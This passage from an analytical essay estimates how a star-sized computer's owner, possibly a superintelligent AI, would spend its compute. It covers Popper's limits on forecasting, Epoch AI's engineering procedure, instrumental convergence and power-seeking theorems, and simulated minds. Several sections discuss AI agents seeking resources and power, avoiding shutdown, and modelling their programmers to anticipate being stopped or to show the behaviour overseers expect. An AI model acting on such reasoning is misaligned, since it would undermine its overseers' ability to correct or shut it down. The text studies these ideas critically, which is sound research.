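Suppose there is a 70% chance that the owner wants to fill the computer with simulated people and a 30% chance that it wants to do mathematics. Suppose also that nobody would simulate people for any other reason. If the owner succeeds half the time, the chance that the computer ends up full of simulated people is 35%. If it succeeds 99% of the time, the chance is 69%. However capable the owner becomes, the chance can't rise above 70%, because the forecaster still doesn't know which goal the owner has.

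In a comment on Vinge that Yampolskiy quotes, Bostrom argues that people will be able to influence a superintelligence's values because they will create it. A forecaster could therefore predict its possible goals by listing the values that the most influential people will probably hold at that time. For each value, some arrangement of the world contains as much of it as possible. Bostrom expects the world to settle into one of these arrangements, which he calls attractors.

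This usefully replaces a question about alien minds with one about people, but the goals people give AI systems may not last. Hutter expects people to try many goals and eventually lose control, as AI systems build more AI systems and competition favours some goals over others.

Even if we know a goal and know that it will last, we may be able to predict little about the result. Anyone who knows the rules of chess can recognise checkmate without being able to predict the final position. If we knew that the computer's owners wanted as much happiness as possible, we could predict a great deal of happiness, but we wouldn't know which arrangement of matter produces the most. The owners might first use the computer to work that out.

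Some predictions don't depend on knowing a mind's final goal. People who found an alien machine full of superconducting cables could guess that its builders wanted to move energy efficiently, even without knowing what the energy was for. Writers on AI call such intermediate aims instrumental goals.

### Discoveries nobody has made yet

The philosopher Karl Popper thought history was unpredictable even without superintelligence. In the 1957 preface to *The Poverty of Historicism*, he argued roughly as follows:

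1. The growth of knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
2. Nobody can predict, by rational or scientific methods, how scientific knowledge will grow.
3. So nobody can predict the future course of history.

Popper was arguing against historicism, the belief that social scientists can discover laws of history and use them to predict the future, as many Marxists hoped to do. His argument depends mainly on the second step, which he defended by saying that we can't anticipate today what we will know only tomorrow. The blog post *Can we predict the future course of history?* gives the example of the internet. If someone in 1957 had clearly understood what the internet was and how it would work, that understanding would have been part of the knowledge of 1957.

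Popper later published a longer proof that no scientific predictor, whether a person or a machine, can predict its own future results by scientific methods. He credited the technique to Alan Turing.

Mises Wire's *Popper and the Course of History* objects that the short defence is true only by definition. If "future knowledge" means knowledge that nobody has yet, then nobody can have it now. A professor could truthfully tell students that they can't know the answers to questions they don't know the answers to, but that wouldn't prove that the exam contained any such questions. People can also foresee a discovery in outline. Some predicted television at the start of the 20th century without knowing how to build it.

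The objection weakens Popper's claim to have proved his case by logic alone. It hardly matters in practice, because important discoveries almost certainly lie ahead, as Mises Wire accepts. An intelligence explosion would make forecasting harder, because a ten-year forecast might then have to allow for a century of discoveries.

Popper accepted some kinds of forecast. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, he thought that scientists mostly make conditional predictions, of the form "if X takes place, then Y will take place". Astronomers can predict eclipses unconditionally because the solar system, unlike human society, is isolated and repeats itself. Popper also distinguished laws, which hold everywhere, from trends, which can stop when conditions change.

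Masrani's *Why longtermism isn't an idea that could save one hundred billion trillion lives* uses this distinction against forecasts of superintelligence. Max Daniel of the Future of Humanity Institute had argued that predicting advanced AI is harder than predicting the climate but not a different kind of problem, since both involve laws and trends. Masrani replies that climate models are based on physical laws, while AI forecasters mostly extrapolate trends such as growth in the number of transistors per chip.

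This is a fair criticism of anyone who gives a date for superintelligence by extending a curve. It doesn't apply to the heat and size limits of very large computers, which come from some of the same radiation physics as climate models. These limits are also conditional predictions, because they describe what such a computer would be like if someone built it.

The distant future can sometimes be easier to predict than the near future. *The Future of Humanity* (Bostrom, 2009) gives the example of a traveller who can be expected to arrive within five hours, even if nobody knows where she will be after one. Bostrom suggests that technology may be similar. He conjectures that if research never effectively stops, people will eventually gain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide. A forecaster could then predict what a very old civilisation would be able to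 do without predicting how it learned to do it. Bostrom admits that some possible technologies may be too difficult for anyone ever to develop.

### Computations with no shortcut

Some programs are hard to predict however clever the forecaster is. The mathematician Henry Rice proved in 1953 that no single method can determine, for every program, whether it will behave in a given way, such as by printing the number 7. Yampolskiy cites this as related to his own result.

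Rice's theorem rules out a single method that works for every program, but a particular program can be easy to predict. One that prints "hello" and stops will never print a 7. Engineers can prove useful facts about much larger programs, especially if they design the programs to be easy to analyse.

The physicist Stephen Wolfram argues that some processes are computationally irreducible, meaning that nobody can find out how they end without working through all the steps. Irreducibility would limit a superintelligence as much as it limits us, and give it a reason to want more computing power.

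Even an irreducible process can be predictable in outline. Israeli and Goldenfeld, whose work Yampolskiy describes, studied cellular automata, which are grids of cells that change according to the state of their neighbours. They built coarser versions that reproduced the originals' large-scale behaviour without the small-scale details. An engineer can predict the pressure of a gas in the same way, without following any of its molecules. A forecaster might predict the total power consumption of a star-sized computer but not the answer to any one calculation.

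### Activity that looks like noise

Hutter asks what people would see if they watched a society of superintelligent programs from outside. At first they might record its activity and study it in slow motion, but they would soon fall behind. If the programs ran a million times faster than people, one day's recording would take about 2,700 years to watch at human speed. Eventually the recording equipment would also fail to keep up, and people could measure only coarse quantities such as heat.

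He adds an argument from information theory. The programs would have reason to compress their data to save memory. Compression works by removing patterns. For example, a computer can store a million zeros as a short instruction to write a million zeros. Data with no patterns left to remove look exactly like random noise, so the more efficient the society became, the less an observer could learn from its signals.

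The second argument is probably too strong. Real machines make errors, so engineers protect data by adding redundancy, which puts some patterns back. More importantly, an observer who can't read a signal may still be able to predict what its sender is doing. A compressed film looks like noise to someone without the right software, but anyone who knows it comes from a film studio can guess what it is.

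The programs could also explain themselves. Hutter thinks they might give people information as fast as they can absorb it, though he expects meaningful conversation to end soon. How much people understood would depend on the kind of superintelligence. If people are already near the upper limit of intelligence, which Hutter doubts, they could follow a slowed-down recording. They could also follow a recording of Vinge's weakly superhuman minds this way, but slowing down a strongly superhuman mind would not help people understand it.

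### Limits from physics and designs that would work

Forecasters can still make progress without understanding the mind. In a reply to Vinge that Yampolskiy quotes, the physicist Michael Nielsen suggests starting with what the laws of physics rule out.

No superintelligence using ordinary computers will ever solve Go by checking every position. Go has about 10^170 possible positions, and all the reachable stars could power only about 10^83 FLOP of ordinary computing in five billion years. Chess is much smaller, with about 10^45 positions. A computer that used all the Sun's power near Landauer's limit could do 10^46 FLOP/s. If each position took 1,000 operations, it could do the arithmetic for every chess position in under two minutes, though moving the data would take longer.

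Physical limits may prevent a superintelligence from solving Go by brute-force search, but it might still solve the game in some cleverer way. Such limits can rule out a method but rarely the result. They are also only as reliable as the physics behind them. Using the physics of their time, people in the 10th century would have been wrong about what the 20th century could do.

Exploratory engineering starts from the other end, with a design that known physics allows. In 1903 the Russian teacher Konstantin Tsiolkovsky used this approach to argue that rockets could reach space, 41 years before one did. His equation was

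final speed = exhaust speed × ln(starting mass / final mass)

Escaping Earth's gravity takes a speed of about 11.2 kilometres per second. Liquid hydrogen and oxygen give an exhaust speed of about 4.4 kilometres per second, so the rocket has to start with about 13 times its final mass, ignoring air resistance and gravity during the climb. Gunpowder gives an exhaust speed of roughly 1 kilometre per second, so the rocket would have to start with about 73,000 times its final mass. Tsiolkovsky could therefore tell which fuels were worth pursuing long before anyone could build such a rocket.

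Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, gives this example and another in its essay *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026). The writer Arthur C. Clarke worked out about 19 years early that three satellites in fixed positions above the equator could relay radio, television and telephone signals to nearly the whole world. Epoch AI admits that it picked successful cases, and that the method might look much worse if anyone could count the failures.

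A good design proves that something is possible, but failing to find one doesn't prove it impossible, because a more capable engineer might succeed. So designs give a lower limit on what a superintelligence could do, and physics gives an upper one. These limits can be far apart, as they are for the efficiency of computer chips.

### Epoch AI's three-step procedure

Epoch AI thinks forecasters have studied how capable AI might become much more carefully than how hard particular technologies are to develop. Cotra, for example, has argued that a fast-growing population of superhuman AI agents would probably invent spacecraft that travel at nearly the speed of light within a year or two. Whether that is plausible depends on how much work such a spacecraft takes, as well as on how clever the agents are. In July 2026 Epoch AI proposed a procedure for finding out:

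1. Choose a specific technology and define it precisely. One example is a probe that can land in another star system, copy itself using local materials and launch the copies onwards at a large fraction of the speed of light.
2. State some assumptions about the AI systems, such as how many there are, how fast they run and what machinery they can operate. They might, for instance, be able to replace any remote worker, with each one needing a single H100 chip.
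3. Estimate how long these systems would take to develop the technology, or what resources they would need.

One of the three objections the essay answers is that such forecasts already exist. Epoch AI replies that most of them forecast economic growth, which is a poor guide to particular technologies. If the world economy grew a hundredfold, it still wouldn't be clear whether people had reached the stars. Others point out that fruit flies can double their numbers in days, which proves that physical things can multiply quickly but not that AI-run factories could. The essay identifies only one public study that combines detailed engineering with assumptions about AI, Binder's work on solar power.

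Another objection is that the future is too uncertain to predict. One reply is that Tsiolkovsky and Clarke made successful predictions despite that uncertainty. Another is that this task is easier than ordinary forecasting, because the forecaster has to find a plausible way to build something, given enough resources, but doesn't have to say when anyone will build it.

The last objection is that nobody can model a superintelligence. It may have very uneven abilities, or do things that people can't understand, just as a chess beginner can't understand a grandmaster's moves. Epoch AI replies that a forecaster can start with something easier to model.

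### What a billion experts could do

Suppose a billion AI systems, each at least as good as the top human experts at nearly all mental work, could develop some technology within a few years. Then a billion much smarter systems could do so too. The forecaster doesn't need to know how the smarter systems think, because at worst they could do what the less capable systems would have done.

A billion such systems could run on a computer much smaller than a planet. At 10^15 FLOP/s each, they would need 10^24 FLOP/s in total. At a generous efficiency of 10^13 FLOP per joule, that would take 10^11 watts, or about 3% of the world's electricity. If each system ran on one H100 chip drawing 700 watts, they would need about 20%.

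The world has roughly ten million researchers, so these systems would increase the research workforce about a hundredfold. If λ in the standard growth model is set to 0.7 to allow for duplicated work, research would go about 25 times faster, as long as nothing else held it back.

Experiments would probably slow down even a superintelligent system. Suppose, with invented figures, that designing an interstellar probe takes two million years of expert work and 30 two-month tests that must be run one after another. A billion experts could do the expert work in about 18 hours, but the tests would still take five years. Smarter systems might learn enough from each test to need only ten, and finish in 20 months. So they should need at most five years, but we can tell very little about the shortest time they could take.

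The argument fails if the smarter systems are worse off in some other way. If each one needed ten times as much computing power, the same computers could run only 100 million of them. For the argument to hold, the systems also need the same tools and materials as the experts, and they must be at least as good at every essential part of the job. A system that was brilliant at physics but worse than a human engineer at spotting a faulty valve might not meet this last condition.

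A negative result is less informative, because smarter systems might be able to build the probe in ten years even if a billion experts couldn't. But people who disagreed about the forecast could then argue about which extra ability would make the difference, such as being able to build the probe with fewer tests.

The argument also leaves out whether the systems would want to build the probe. As Bostrom notes, having a capability doesn't mean that anyone will use it in a particular way, or at all. Airlines flew passengers faster than sound for 27 years and stopped in 2003, although engineers still knew how to do it. A billion experts who could launch interstellar probes might study medicine or play chess instead. Smarter systems would have even more options, so proving that they could do something doesn't help predict which option they would choose.

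## Finding the uses of computing power that would serve almost any goal

A forecaster who doesn't know what the owner of a star-sized computer wants can still work out what would help it achieve most goals it might have. Omohundro (2008) used this reasoning in *The Basic AI Drives* to argue that even AI systems with harmless goals could do harm. He described several "drives", meaning tendencies that an advanced system will have unless its designers explicitly counteract them. He thought such systems would protect themselves and their goals from interference, acquire resources and use them efficiently.

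Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, avoids the word "drive" because it suggests an urge. People fill in their tax returns without any urge to do so, because the trouble that would follow if they didn't would get in the way of other things they want. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any terminal goal, which is something an agent wants for its own sake.
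2. Some intermediate aims would improve the chances of success for a wide range of terminal goals, in a wide range of situations.
3. The more intelligent an agent is, the more likely it is to notice this.
4. So many intelligent agents will probably pursue these aims, whatever they want in the end.

According to Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis, certain aims are useful for almost any goal. He lists survival, keeping one's goals, better thinking, better technology and more resources. Computing power can help with all of them.

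### Two opposed goals with the same first step

Suppose one AI system wants Mars to be as warm as possible in ten years, and another, in a separate world, wants it to be as cold as possible. Each starts with one data centre. In any year, a data centre can either work on the planet's climate or build another data centre. A system that builds for the first n years has 2^n data centres for the remaining 10 − n years, so the climate work it gets done, in data-centre-years, is

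work = 2^n × (10 − n)

| Years spent building first | Climate work done |
|---|---|
| 0 | 10 |
| 2 | 32 |
| 4 | 96 |
| 6 | 256 |
| 8 | 512 |
| 9 | 512 |

Both systems do best by building data centres for at least eight years, although they have opposite goals. If they had only two years, building first would gain them nothing, and if they had one, it would leave no time to work on the climate. Building first would also gain nothing if the whole job took only two data-centre-years. The shared first step therefore depends on the goal being large enough, the systems having enough time, and growth taking few resources.

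### Research and planning

Better AI and better technology make all later work more efficient. Genewein and colleagues think a large part of the compute added over the next decade may go into AI research, or into simulations that generate training data. The returns fall as designs approach physical limits. Once chips were close to Landauer's limit, for example, researchers could make large improvements only through reversible computing. The owner of the computing power may also stop developing a technology before it reaches those limits. Bostrom suggests that even a superintelligence with no rivals might leave a technology undeveloped because it had no use for it, or because the technology could threaten the superintelligence's stability.

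Whether more compute improves a plan depends on the problem. Arbital's *Advanced agent properties* describes a problem as rich if extra computing power keeps finding better solutions. A computer planning routes for a thousand delivery vans can keep finding slightly shorter routes for a very long time. Tic-tac-toe isn't rich, and neither is guessing the combination of a safe if a near miss gives no clue and there are far too many combinations to try.

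Planning also uses information. A theorem by I. J. Good, who also introduced the idea of an intelligence explosion, shows that free information never makes an ideally rational agent expect to do worse, since the agent can always ignore it. But information that won't change any decision is worth nothing, so further planning has no value once it wouldn't change what the owner does. Bostrom gives the example of a young sea squirt, which swims about until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently and then digests part of its own brain.

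### Modelling rivals

An owner with rivals has a reason to predict what they will do, which could take a great deal of compute. Suppose two owners have equal computers, and neither can predict the other's thinking exactly without simulating all of it. Running that simulation at full speed would take an owner's whole machine. They can't both do it, because each simulation would have to include the rival's simulation of the owner running it, which would include another simulation of the rival, and so on without end. Both therefore have to use simplified models. Having the better model may determine who wins, so each has a reason to use a little more compute on its model than the other does.

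Genewein and colleagues expect something similar in computer security, where cheaper AI gives both attackers and defenders a reason to use much more of it. An AI system's rivals can also include the people in charge of it. Arbital points out that a system able to model its programmers could work out that they might try to stop it, and could learn which behaviour they expect to see.

Modelling an opponent doesn't help when the opponent acts at random. No computer can outguess a rock-paper-scissors player who rolls a die before every move. Modelling would also matter less if rivals could inspect each other's goals. Bostrom suggests that agents might make keeping their agreements a terminal goal and let others verify the change. Otherwise, the benefit of putting more computing power into modelling depends on how much the rival uses, so it may stay high long after chip research has stopped finding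 improvements. Bostrom admits that nobody fully understands how the possibility of powerful rivals would affect an agent's instrumental goals.

### Defence and error-checking

A modest amount of extra hardware can protect an owner against accidents. Suppose a stored bit has a one-in-a-million chance of flipping before the next check. With three copies and a majority vote, the chance of a wrong result is about 3 in a trillion, because at least two copies would have to flip. With five copies, it is about 1 in 10^17. A few more copies would make such errors negligible even in a very large memory.

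This assumes that the copies fail independently. An intelligent attacker would look for a flaw that all of them share, and adding copies of the same program would not remove it. More computing power therefore soon stops adding much security against accidents, but it may keep adding security against attackers for as long as there are attackers.

### More energy and matter

All these activities use energy and matter, so most owners would have some reason to acquire more. Bostrom argues that this applies even to a superintelligence that cares only about its home planet. It could use resources from elsewhere to compute better ways of arranging the planet, or to build stronger defences around it. The gain might be small, but the superintelligence would need to commit few resources to get it, since one successful self-copying probe could start the expansion.

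An owner that gives little weight to the distant future might still send probes to gather resources that would arrive in 100 million years. It would put a low value on those resources, but the cost of launching a later probe would also lie far in the future, and the owner would discount it in the same way.

The returns from acquiring more matter end when the expansion of the universe carries the remaining galaxies out of reach, but for some purposes they fall much earlier. A computer a billion light-years away can't help with a decision that has to be made at home within a million years. Distant matter is most useful to an owner who reaches it first and whose terminal goal can be satisfied anywhere.

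### An agent that strips regions it doesn't care about

*Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) turns the argument into a mathematical model. The model's universe consists of separate regions. At each step, an agent divides its resources among the regions and takes an action in each. Some actions need resources and some produce them. The agent scores the final state of every region and chooses the strategy with the highest total score.

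Suppose that the agent is indifferent to one region, and that some course of action there at least repays what it uses, as solar panels repay the energy that went into making them. If the agent's best strategy leaves enough resources free to start, the model gives three results:

- At least one best strategy extracts resources from the region.
- If those resources would let the agent score higher elsewhere than it could without them, every best strategy extracts some.
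- The same is true if the agent does care about the region, as long as the gain elsewhere is larger than the whole range of its possible scores there.

Their main example is a universe made of bits, in which an agent wants as many 1s as possible in the regions it cares about. The agent can burn any bit, which destroys it and yields one unit of energy, and can use one unit to change a 0 into a 1. Suppose the agent cares about a single region containing 0, 0 and 1. Using only that region, it can burn one 0 to change the other and finish with two 1s. If it instead burns two bits from a region it doesn't care about, it can change both 0s and finish with three 1s.

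In Benson-Tilsen and Soares's model, an agent that can benefit from the resources of both Earth and space will take both. This contradicts the suggestion that powerful machines would leave Earth alone because space contains far more energy. But the agent in the model always finds the best strategy without using any resources to think, and it isn't part of the universe it acts on. Benson-Tilsen and Soares can represent computing power only crudely, for example by letting the agent act more often once it has certain resources. Their theorems therefore can't show how much computing power an agent would want, or when it would have enough.

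### Counting the goals that favour keeping options open

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, consider many goals at once. Their agent moves between a finite number of states, each with its own reward, and always follows the best possible policy. They define the power of a state as

power = (1 − γ)/γ × the average of (V − R)

V is the highest total reward the agent can get starting from that state. R is the reward for the state itself, which the agent can no longer affect. γ (gamma) is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much the agent values a reward one step later, compared with the same reward now. The average covers all the reward functions the agent might have.

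Suppose each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. An agent that has shut down stays in one state forever, so its power is 1/2, the average of one random number. If an agent can choose freely between two states and stay in either, its power is 2/3, the average of the larger of two random numbers. With n such states, its power is n/(n + 1). Ten options give 0.91 and a hundred give 0.99, so in this simple case adding more options soon makes little difference.

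The theorems of Turner and colleagues concern what is best for "most" reward functions, meaning most of the ways of reshuffling any given function's rewards among the states. Suppose a patient agent could settle in any of ten states, one of which is being shut down. If the ten rewards are all different, shutdown has the highest reward in only a tenth of the reshufflings. More generally, if one action leads to a copy of everything another leads to, plus something more, the first is the better choice at least as often as the second. In the video game Pac-Man, most reward functions favour staying alive, including ones unrelated to the game's score.

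Turner and colleagues prove this for perfect agents in finite worlds. They only conjecture that such agents would accumulate resources at the expense of others. According to *The Veto Variable* (2026), Turner and Tadepalli (2022) extended the results to a broad class of decision-makers that can be directed toward different goals.

*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) comes closer to a result about compute. Tarsney compares options by the range of outcomes each lets an agent bring about, and with what probability. If one option allows everything another does and more, an agent with random goals is more likely to choose the first. If the first also widens the range in every direction, the agent is practically certain to choose it. Tarsney suggests that money, energy and compute could have this effect.

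Few real choices are so simple, because getting more compute usually means giving up something else. Tarsney also proves that no convergent instrumental goal can rank every pair of options, so a forecaster will often need to know what the agent wants. He expects predictions to work better for agents with a good chance of near-absolute power, which may include the owner of a star's worth of computers.

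### Useful does not mean worth pursuing

Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, objects that Bostrom moves too quickly from the claim that something would be useful to an agent to the claim that the agent would pursue it. Gallow could do more of what he wants if he were a billionaire, but he doesn't try to become one because it would take too much of his time. An AI system that wanted only to fetch someone a quart of milk as soon as possible would be foolish to stop and build a data centre.

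Gallow then models an agent with random desires. In a single choice between any two actions, it is equally likely to prefer either. But he finds that the agent somewhat favours actions that leave less to chance, often prefers to keep its present desires, and favours choices that allow more choices later. For example, the agent might have to choose between taking today's prize, which ends the game, and waiting for a different one tomorrow. If there are ten prizes, today's is its favourite only one time in ten, so it will usually wait.

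Gallow denies that these tendencies amount to seeking survival or resources. An agent might prefer repeated rounds of Russian roulette to a safe option that ends the game, because the roulette could lead to more choices. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* argues that instrumental rationality doesn't even require agents to keep their goals.

A reader replied to Gallow that most random goals would favour more control over the future. Gallow answered that he wasn't confident what would happen in such a case, only in what he had proved. His paper therefore identifies a gap in the argument but doesn't show that agents wouldn't seek compute. Buying a general-purpose computer also leaves many later uses open, so it is more like waiting for a better prize than like making a single choice. Whether it is worth the cost and delay still depends on the goal, as the milk example shows.

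### What the theorems count

In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) accepts that power is useful for many goals. He doubts that this gives many agents a reason to seek so much of it that they permanently disempower humanity. Most people would like more money, but few would rob a bank even if they could get away with it, because they care about other things too.

His main objection to Turner's theorems replaces the single shutdown state with what he calls Dreamland, a large network of harmless states in which the agent counts sheep and which it can never leave. By the same method of counting, most reward functions now favour Dreamland. If a clever agent would realise that these states are all much like being shut down, the number of states is a poor guide to what it would do, and it was a poor guide in the original case too.

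Thorstad also asks why reshuffled goals should matter. Someone who values helping an old lady across the road at 1 and robbing her at −100 would rob her if the numbers were swapped. That doesn't mean this person nearly became a robber, because their upbringing didn't assign the numbers at random. Training doesn't assign an AI system's goals at random either, although it can still go wrong.

These objections undermine any attempt to turn the theorems into a probability that AI systems will seize power. They weaken forecasts about compute less, because an owner can build more computers without seizing power. The Mars example compares drawbacks and benefits for two stated goals rather than counting possible goals, and a forecaster could make the same comparison for any list of goals that people might plausibly give an AI system.

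### Goals that are small or soon satisfied

Even an agent with a modest goal could use a lot of computing power. Bostrom gives the example of an agent that wants to make exactly 32 paperclips. After making them, it could use more resources to check that there really are 32, then check again, and so on indefinitely.

An agent would keep checking endlessly only if checking used up nothing it cares about, because even a tiny loss per check would eventually outweigh the gain. Suppose the chance of a mistake is 1%, and each check removes nine-tenths of the remaining risk. If success is worth 1 and each check uses resources worth a millionth, the fourth check gains about nine millionths and is worth making. The fifth gains less than one millionth, so the agent stops after four.

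Designers could also try to build agents that accept any result above some threshold, an idea Benson-Tilsen and Soares trace to the economist Herbert Simon. They warn that this may not be safe, since such an agent could pass the threshold by building a second, more ambitious agent. An agent with a modest goal has little need for a planet-sized computer, but it might not stop others from building one.

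### Evidence from AI systems

Early experiments showed that an AI agent can start to pursue something for its own sake that was first useful only as a means. Thorstad describes a simple agent that learned to collect keys and open chests with them. When researchers gave it plenty of keys, it collected them and ignored the chests. An AI system trained to acquire compute for research could conceivably keep acquiring it after the research stopped being useful.

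Thorstad thinks language models are much less likely to make such crude mistakes. He asked GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, whether it would give every living person tumours to find a cure for cancer faster, and it refused. The refusal shows that the model could recognise what was wrong with the plan, but it is weaker evidence of how a more capable system would act with real resources and a long task to finish.

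In September 2026 *The Veto Variable* said researchers had proved power-seeking for idealised agents or measured it in small simulated worlds. It was still an open question whether the leading trained models internally treat being shut down as undesirable. Turner has argued that trained systems don't necessarily try to maximise the reward used in their training, so his theorems may not apply to them directly.

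OpenAI's heavy spending on experiments is clearer evidence that owners of computing power use it as a means to other goals. But people made that decision, so it isn't evidence of what AI systems would do without human direction.

### When research and security are saturated

Instrumental uses could run for a very long time and still take up only a small part of a computer's life. Suppose, with invented figures, that an owner expects its computer to run for a billion years, and that the computer performs 10% below the best possible design. Each round of research halves that gap. The first round occupies the whole computer for a year, and each later round takes ten times as long as the one before.

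The first round gains 5% of a billion years, or 50 million years' worth of work. The sixth takes 100,000 years and gains about 1.6 million. The seventh would take a million years and gain only about 780,000, so the owner stops after six. The six rounds take 111,111 years in total, or about 0.01% of the computer's life.

Rivals could force the owner to devote far more computing to modelling and defence. Without them, nearly the whole billion years would be left for whatever the owner wanted the computer for, such as proving theorems or running simulated people. A forecaster can't predict that use with the argument from instrumental goals, which covers only the steps an owner takes towards its goal. In the Mars example, a forecaster could correctly predict eight years of building data centres without knowing whether the planet would end up warmer or colder.

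## Estimating the uses that depend on what the systems or their owners value

Once further research and security are no longer worth the computing time they take, the use of the remaining time depends on what the computer's owner values for its own sake. People have been suggesting uses for it for decades, but most proposals describe something the proposer would enjoy or admire. That is a reason to suspect projection, the habit of attributing the forecaster's own interests to the machines.

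Human interests are good evidence of how a computer will be used if it belongs to people, or to AI systems that want what people want, but very weak evidence if it belongs to a system with goals nobody chose. It therefore helps to ask who would have to be in charge for each forecast to come true. It also helps to ask how much computing the use would take, since some popular proposals would leave a star-sized computer almost idle.

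### Digital people

A digital mind is a mind that runs as software, whether or not it is conscious. The robotics researcher Hans Moravec described one way people might become digital minds. In *Pigs in Cyberspace* (Moravec, 1992), someone whose brain is failing replaces it bit by bit with electronic parts that work at least as well, until nothing biological is left.

*Are you living in a computer simulation?* (Bostrom, 2003) estimates that imitating a human brain takes between 10^14 and 10^17 operations a second. At 10^15 operations a second, simulating an 80-year life takes about 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP. On today's best chips, the simulation would use 100 watts throughout, as much as an incandescent light bulb. Simulating convincing surroundings need not add much computation, because all the senses together take in only about 10^8 bits a second.

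Even with today's chips, everyone alive today could live this way on one 500-trillionth of a computer that used the Sun's whole output. Filling the computer would take about 4 × 10^24 people. Many people would like to live longer, but they may not want so many others to exist. To fill the computer, someone would have to want new people for their own sake, as some philosophers do because they think each extra happy life makes the world better.

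Moravec also calculated how many people a solar system could store. He allowed 10^18 bits for a person with a body and immediate surroundings, and 100 atoms for each bit. At that rate, 10^56 atoms could store 10^30 cities of a million people. But the planets contain only about 10^54 atoms, so nearly all the material would have to come from the Sun. The planets alone could store 10^34 people. Near Landauer's limit, the Sun could power only about 10^31 of them at once, so 999 in every 1,000 would be in storage at any moment.

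Moravec did not expect recognisably human minds to do well there. Simulating a body takes extra computing time, and he thought competition would tempt people to discard the body, then their senses, then their ways of thinking, until they were no longer human. His forecast still shows signs of projecting American life in 1992 onto these minds, which have no bodies but pay commission to agents, borrow from banks and buy art at fluctuating prices.

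### Replaying human history

Moravec thought that far more capable minds would take about as much interest in us as we take in bacteria, which is little but not zero. If such a mind recalled a person in enough detail, it would be simulating that person, who would then be as alive as anyone. With so much computing power, minds with even a slight interest in the past would replay our history many times. Moravec concluded that the present moment is almost certainly one of the replays.

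Bostrom's 2003 paper gives this idea a more careful form, now known as the simulation argument. He calls a simulation of humanity's entire mental history an ancestor simulation, and calls a civilisation "posthuman" once it has most of the technology that physics allows. He takes for granted that a computer would be conscious if it reproduced the workings of a brain in enough detail. The share of people with experiences like ours who live in simulations is then

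f_sim = (f_P × f_I × N) / (f_P × f_I × N + 1)

where f_P is the fraction of civilisations at our level that become posthuman, f_I is the fraction of those that are interested in running ancestor simulations, and N is the average number that each interested civilisation runs.

Suppose that one civilisation in a hundred becomes posthuman, one in a hundred of those is interested in running simulations of people like us, and each interested one runs a million. That averages 100 simulations per civilisation, so about 99% of people like us are simulated. If only one posthuman civilisation in ten billion is interested, the share falls to one in a million.

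Because N could be enormous, Bostrom concludes that at least one of these must hold: almost no civilisations become posthuman, almost no posthuman civilisations run such simulations, or almost everyone like us is in a simulation. In the last case, he argues, we should believe that we are in one too, unless we have evidence that sets us apart. He says we shouldn't assume we are the original people, living before anyone has built the simulations, because if everyone in our position assumed this, nearly all of them would be wrong.

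The argument gives no value for f_I, which a forecaster would need to predict how people or machines will use their computers. But it implies that anyone who is sure our descendants will run many ancestor simulations has to accept that we probably live in one already. Few philosophers go that far. Harris reports in *The Simulation Argument Reconsidered* that Bostrom has put the chance at about 20% and the philosopher David Chalmers at about 25%. In *The Simulation Argument FAQ* (2025), Bostrom calls it "substantial" and prefers not to give a number.

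Bostrom notes that many people would run ancestor simulations if they could, but that posthumans might find this wish silly. They might have nothing left to learn from our history, and they could get pleasure more efficiently by stimulating their reward centres directly. A moral objection could also stop the simulations, but only if posthumans could enforce a ban on everyone with a large enough computer.

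A lack of computing power is unlikely to stop them from simulating all of human history. Bostrom multiplies 100 billion people by 50 years each and by the computing power of a brain, and puts the total at 10^33 to 10^36 operations, though his inputs actually give about 10^34 to 10^37. He compares this with an estimate of 10^42 operations a second for a planet-sized computer. That estimate is too high for ordinary computing, because a planet the size of Jupiter at room temperature can radiate only enough heat for about 10^39 FLOP/s. Even at that lower speed, the simulation would use only about a hundredth of a second of the computer's capacity.

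### How much of the world to include

Those totals cover only brains. *Astrophysical constraints on the simulation hypothesis for this Universe* (Vazza, 2025) estimates the energy needed to simulate the physical world as well. It finds that the visible universe doesn't contain enough energy to simulate itself at the smallest scale physicists recognise. Just starting a simulation of Earth at that scale would take the energy in all the stars of a globular cluster.

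Vazza also considers a coarser simulation of Earth, with only enough detail to match what physicists observe when high-energy neutrinos pass through the planet. Setting it up would take about as much energy as the Sun puts out in two minutes, but running it would be hopelessly slow even on a black hole, the fastest computer he considers.

Bostrom replies that nobody needs to simulate all that. The computer can leave out the interior of the Earth, and fill in what a microscope shows only when somebody looks through it. Eliott Edge and Chad Ashton Brown argue similarly in *Physicists Keep Refuting the Wrong Simulation Hypothesis*, a commentary on Vazza's paper, that a simulation has to reproduce people's experience, and physics only where they notice it. By their account, Vazza answers that simulating one consistent world for many people would soon require a great deal of physics, especially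 once those people did experiments.

Bostrom has the stronger argument in this exchange, since his 2003 paper already called a full simulation of the universe infeasible. But nobody has worked out how much computing power it would take to simulate a world that stays convincing when its inhabitants run experiments. An owner who only wanted to watch the French Revolution could leave out particle physics. So even a forecaster who knew that the owner would simulate the past would need to know the purpose of the simulation to estimate the computing power it required.

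### Replaying 500 million years of evolution

An owner might want to go back much further, perhaps to learn which kinds of intelligent species tend to evolve and what they value. Such knowledge could be useful for dealing with distant civilisations. A 2026 essay on animal welfare estimates the cost of simulating every animal neuron since about the time animals became common:

1. About 10^25 neurons are alive in the world's animals at any moment, most of them in insects and other small invertebrates.
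2. 500 million years is 1.6 × 10^16 seconds, so the simulation has to cover roughly 10^41 neuron-seconds.
3. A detailed model of one neuron's electrical behaviour takes about 10^7 FLOP for each second of the neuron's life.
4. The total is about 10^41 × 10^7 = 10^48 FLOP.

The essay estimates that a Dyson swarm could do 10^42 FLOP/s and finish one replay in about three weeks. That capacity looks too high, because the essay assumes chips that use a million times as much energy as Landauer's limit requires. A swarm running at the limit at room temperature could do about 10^46 FLOP/s, so one with these chips could do about 10^40, and a replay would take about three years.

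Using the two capacities worked out earlier for the whole Sun gives

10^48 / (4 × 10^39) = 2.5 × 10^8 seconds, or about eight years, with today's chips

10^48 / 10^46 = 100 seconds, near Landauer's limit

The level of detail affects the answer even more than the chips do:

| What the computer simulates | FLOP | Today's chips | Near Landauer's limit |
|---|---|---|---|
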